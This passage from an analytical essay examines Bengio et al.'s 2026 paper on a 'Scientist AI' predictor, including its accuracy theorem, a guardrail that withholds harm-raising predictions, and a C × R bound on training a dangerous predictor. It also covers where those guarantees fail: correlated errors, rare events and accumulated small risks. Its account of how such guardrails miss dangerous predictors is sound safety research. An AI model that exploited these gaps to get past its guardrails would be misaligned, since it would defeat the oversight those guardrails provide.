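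They also list limiting overcaution as an open problem, and suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The demonstrations could establish that familiar actions are safe, but would help less with actions the mentor has never taken.

### Confident departures from the posterior

The two theorems assume an exact posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) considers a neural network that only approximates one. The network is the central part of Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, and it estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true.

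The predictor's training data distinguish facts from claims. A measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact, but most text becomes a record that a person or organisation said something. A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that would help explain each record. If the record is that someone claimed X, one of these statements must be "X is true", and the predictor has to estimate its probability. According to the paper, maximum likelihood applied directly to the observed statements would provide no training signal for this estimate. The paper sets out what the sorting of facts and claims must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm.

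The paper's accuracy result is a proof that the share of questions on which the predictor confidently departs from the exact posterior tends to zero as computing power grows. For a chosen level ρ, the predictor confidently departs from the posterior when its probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that extreme. With ρ at 2 percent, for example, giving a flood a probability below 1 percent would count if the posterior probability were above 2 percent.

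The proof is short because the main assumption nearly implies the result. Every such failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the predictor and the posterior. The paper assumes that, with enough training, the share of questions with a gap above any fixed size tends to zero, so the share of failures must as well. The result shows what convergence would achieve, but not whether a real network will converge or how much computing power this would take.

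With ρ at 2 percent, a predictor that gives a flood a probability of one in a billion when the posterior is one in 1,000 does not count as failing, because both probabilities are below 2 percent. To cover one-in-a-million risks, ρ would have to be below one in a million, and the predictor's errors would have to shrink accordingly.

The result also concerns only the share of questions on which the predictor fails, so the remaining failures could be among the most dangerous. If that share fell to one in 10,000, a gate adjusted every 30 seconds would still have about 100 such failures a year. The paper acknowledges that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions, and recommends wider safety margins when the stakes are high.

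### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

The paper's safety theorem instead addresses the risk that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause a disaster. A guardrail withholds any prediction whose release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer. In the paper, a predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of the harm above a set limit even with this guardrail.

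The theorem groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. The proof adds up the bands and gives

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in every band, and training made dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million. The algebra is simple, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small.

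For C, the paper relies on a rule that training must never reward or penalise a predictor for the effects of its predictions. Suppose a town acts on flood forecasts, and a developer keeps whichever forecaster is followed by the fewest floods. This selects forecasters for their influence over the town as well as their accuracy. Under the rule, the developer may compare forecasts only with the posterior based on a fixed dataset. Observations made after deployment may enter a new dataset for a later predictor. If no training signal favours dangerous predictors, training could make them more common only by accident.

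For R, the paper argues that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail might have to make 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users before the chatbot harmed them all. If each judgement independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, the probability that all 10,000 were wrong would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper says that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

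But the figure is so small because the errors are treated as independent, and a single false belief can cause many errors at once. A predictor that wrongly rated a dam's core as sound could approve every dangerous adjustment. The five weather networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong storms all made the same mistake about Hurricane Lee, though no signal rewarded them for coordinating. If one ordinary error can lead to the harm, R may not be small, and the paper doesn't claim to cover such harms.

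An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a predictor answers a million questions, 100 of which matter for a certain harm, and its errors point in a random direction in the space of all answers. On average, those 100 questions account for one ten-thousandth of the total squared error. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they account for at least 1 percent is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

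The paper warns that this argument can fail if the dangerous errors lie in directions that hardly affect the training loss. Errors about rare events hardly affect log loss. The paper requires training to give safety questions significant weight, which would help, and it does not require log loss. An objective based on errors in the log-odds would penalise such mistakes much more heavily.

Nobody can compute C or R in practice. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among many trained networks, and notes that finding a lot of them would refute the claim that R is small. Finding none would not prove that R is small. The paper reports no experiments and lists tests of its assumptions as future work.

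The theorem also needs a separate assumption that a guardrail with the exact posterior would be safe over the whole period of use, because many small increases in risk could add up. If 1,000 released predictions each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases were additive, a risk of one in a billion would become about one in 45,000.

The paper's definition of a dangerous predictor measures harm by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen, so it excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The second theorem of 2024 bounds harm under the true theory, but only for a system with exact posteriors. Neither result bounds the actual harm from a system that has to approximate its posterior.

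Suppose a dam's records contain so little information about its core that the exact posterior gives the theory that it has a weak layer a probability of one in a billion. A predictor that reproduces this figure is perfectly honest in the paper's sense. If the core does have a weak layer, the guardrail may let the operators empty the reservoir and the dam may collapse, but the predictor would still not count as dangerous.
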